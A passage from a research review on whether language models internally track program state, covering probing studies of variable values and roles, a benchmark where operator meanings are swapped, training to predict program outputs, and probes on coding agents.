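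The one positive result came from programs where the model had to follow a value that the text didn't display. Probes on six models found the correct value in the activations behind wrong answers at 5.8 to 9.3 times the stricter baseline. The correct value was often the model's second choice, and the probes never did better than the model's own final scores. So some models do carry computed values, but the evidence from ordinary Python is too weak to say how common this is.

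Probes beat the stricter baseline in *Legible Failures* (2026), an earlier study of the same kind. The prompt paired entities with tasks and then asked for one entity's task. When the models answered wrongly, probes beat guessing among the listed tasks by 19.6 percentage points, so the activations must contain some information about which task belonged to which entity. But the prompt stated every pairing, so the models only had to retrieve the answer and didn't have to execute anything. Beating this baseline also wouldn't rule out the alternative explanation for the Karel results, that the probe calculates the state from a record of the commands.

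### Familiar symbols with new rules

A different approach is to change the rules of the language and tell the model about it. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues gave models the formal rules of a small language based on C and asked them to predict the values of all variables at the end of a program. In one version, familiar operators exchange meanings, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another, the meanings stay the same but unfamiliar letters from an ancient script replace the symbols.

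These are the percentages of correct answers on 162 short programs written by people, for five reasoning models that all date from 2025:

| | Ordinary symbols | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models did far better with the unfamiliar symbols than with the exchanged ones. The two should be about equally hard if the only difficulty were following written rules, so the learned meaning of + must have interfered with the new rule. Notation also matters, since QwQ's score on exchanged meanings rose from 7% to 71% when the researchers wrote the rules in a different formal system.

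Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little accuracy on short programs, so a model could already avoid the interference there in 2025. On much longer, randomly generated programs, its score fell from 69% with ordinary symbols to 39% with exchanged meanings. Even among the short programs, no model wrote out every step and rule correctly for more than 35%. A correct final value is therefore weak evidence that a model kept a complete running record, though some of these failures may come from naming the wrong rule rather than losing track of the values.

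Training can improve this kind of tracking. In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model from 2024. Rewarding the model only when its programs passed their tests improved its ability to infer variables' final values by just 4%. Their method also has the model predict these values for its own failed programs, with a reward equal to the fraction it gets right. This method improved accuracy on a benchmark for predicting program outputs by 15.5% and code generation by 4.6%.

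### Variable roles and coding agents

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (October 2026), Vasson, Ognev and colleagues looked for the role that a variable plays, which is more abstract than its value. A "stepper" runs through a predictable series, such as 0, 1, 2. A "gatherer" builds up a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far, such as the lowest price. The study covers five open models released between 2024 and 2026, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters.

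Linear probes identified the roles better than classifiers given only the variable's name or the characters of the code. For the most-wanted holder, the probe was only slightly better than the character-based classifier, scoring 0.95 against 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. When the researchers edited programs to remove a role, the probes scored the original higher in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the character-based classifier. But the probes still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one made little difference, so the probes didn't depend mainly on names.

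Removing a role's direction from the activations often removed the role from the code the model wrote, but usually broke the program as well. In Gemma 3 12B (2025), the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and the program passed its tests in only 15 of them. When the researchers counted only working programs, these edits were not clearly better than random ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models use the roles, though they may use them in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

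Coding agents are language models that edit a project over many steps and run its tests. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) probed two such models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, during 22,714 attempts at real software tasks. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a program with a given property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best scores were 0.83 for whether the current program passes its tests and 0.78 for whether it compiles. On a benchmark where nearly all the programs compile, the compilation score stayed below 0.60.

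Agents read test results as they work, so the text in the model's context may already reveal whether the program is correct. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which shows that they couldn't succeed by memorising examples but doesn't rule out that the probes trained on real labels relied on clues in the text. A classifier given the same text but not the model's activations would be a better comparison.

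The study also reports that probes can predict the result of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. But each step keeps the result of the latest edit until the next one, and the median run has only two edits in 52 steps, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues compare the probes with chance rather than with a no-change baseline like the one Jin and Rinard used for Karel. They say they haven't tested whether the agents use the information.

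### Reproduced, failed and untested findings

The results match those from small models best when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, as with the invented city:

| Finding in small models | Evidence from general language models |
|---|---|
| Probes can read facts that the prompt doesn't state | Reproduced for real places and in some Python tests; not established for ordinary Python programs |
| A model can represent a fact without using it reliably | Supported by the experiments of Lepori and colleagues, though without edits |
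| Changing an encoded fact produces behaviour that suits it | Partly reproduced for spatial words; no clear effect for variable roles in working programs |
| Learning the real rules makes program states easier to read than equally simple alternative rules | Not tested |
| The model encodes where each move leads | Not tested |
| Navigation fails because the model loses its position, not because its map is wrong | Not tested; the altered routes of Xia and colleagues leave both explanations open |

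Some of the failures are stronger evidence than others. The Python probes mostly examined the models' mistakes, where the correct value is least likely to be present. The edits to variable roles used small groups of tasks and perhaps unsuitable directions. By contrast, the drop in accuracy with exchanged operators is large and direct, but it was measured on models from 2025, one of which had almost no trouble with the short programs. It is weak evidence about models released since then.

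The maze study also measured only the outputs of commercial models, while the researchers who probed or edited activations worked with other, open models. Researchers could do both with an open model that solves mazes given as lists of connections. They could find the model's feature for a connection that the maze lacks, switch it on before the model starts to answer, and check whether the path goes through the wall there. Repeating the edit after the model has written out its reasoning would show whether it still relies on that feature or now follows its own text.
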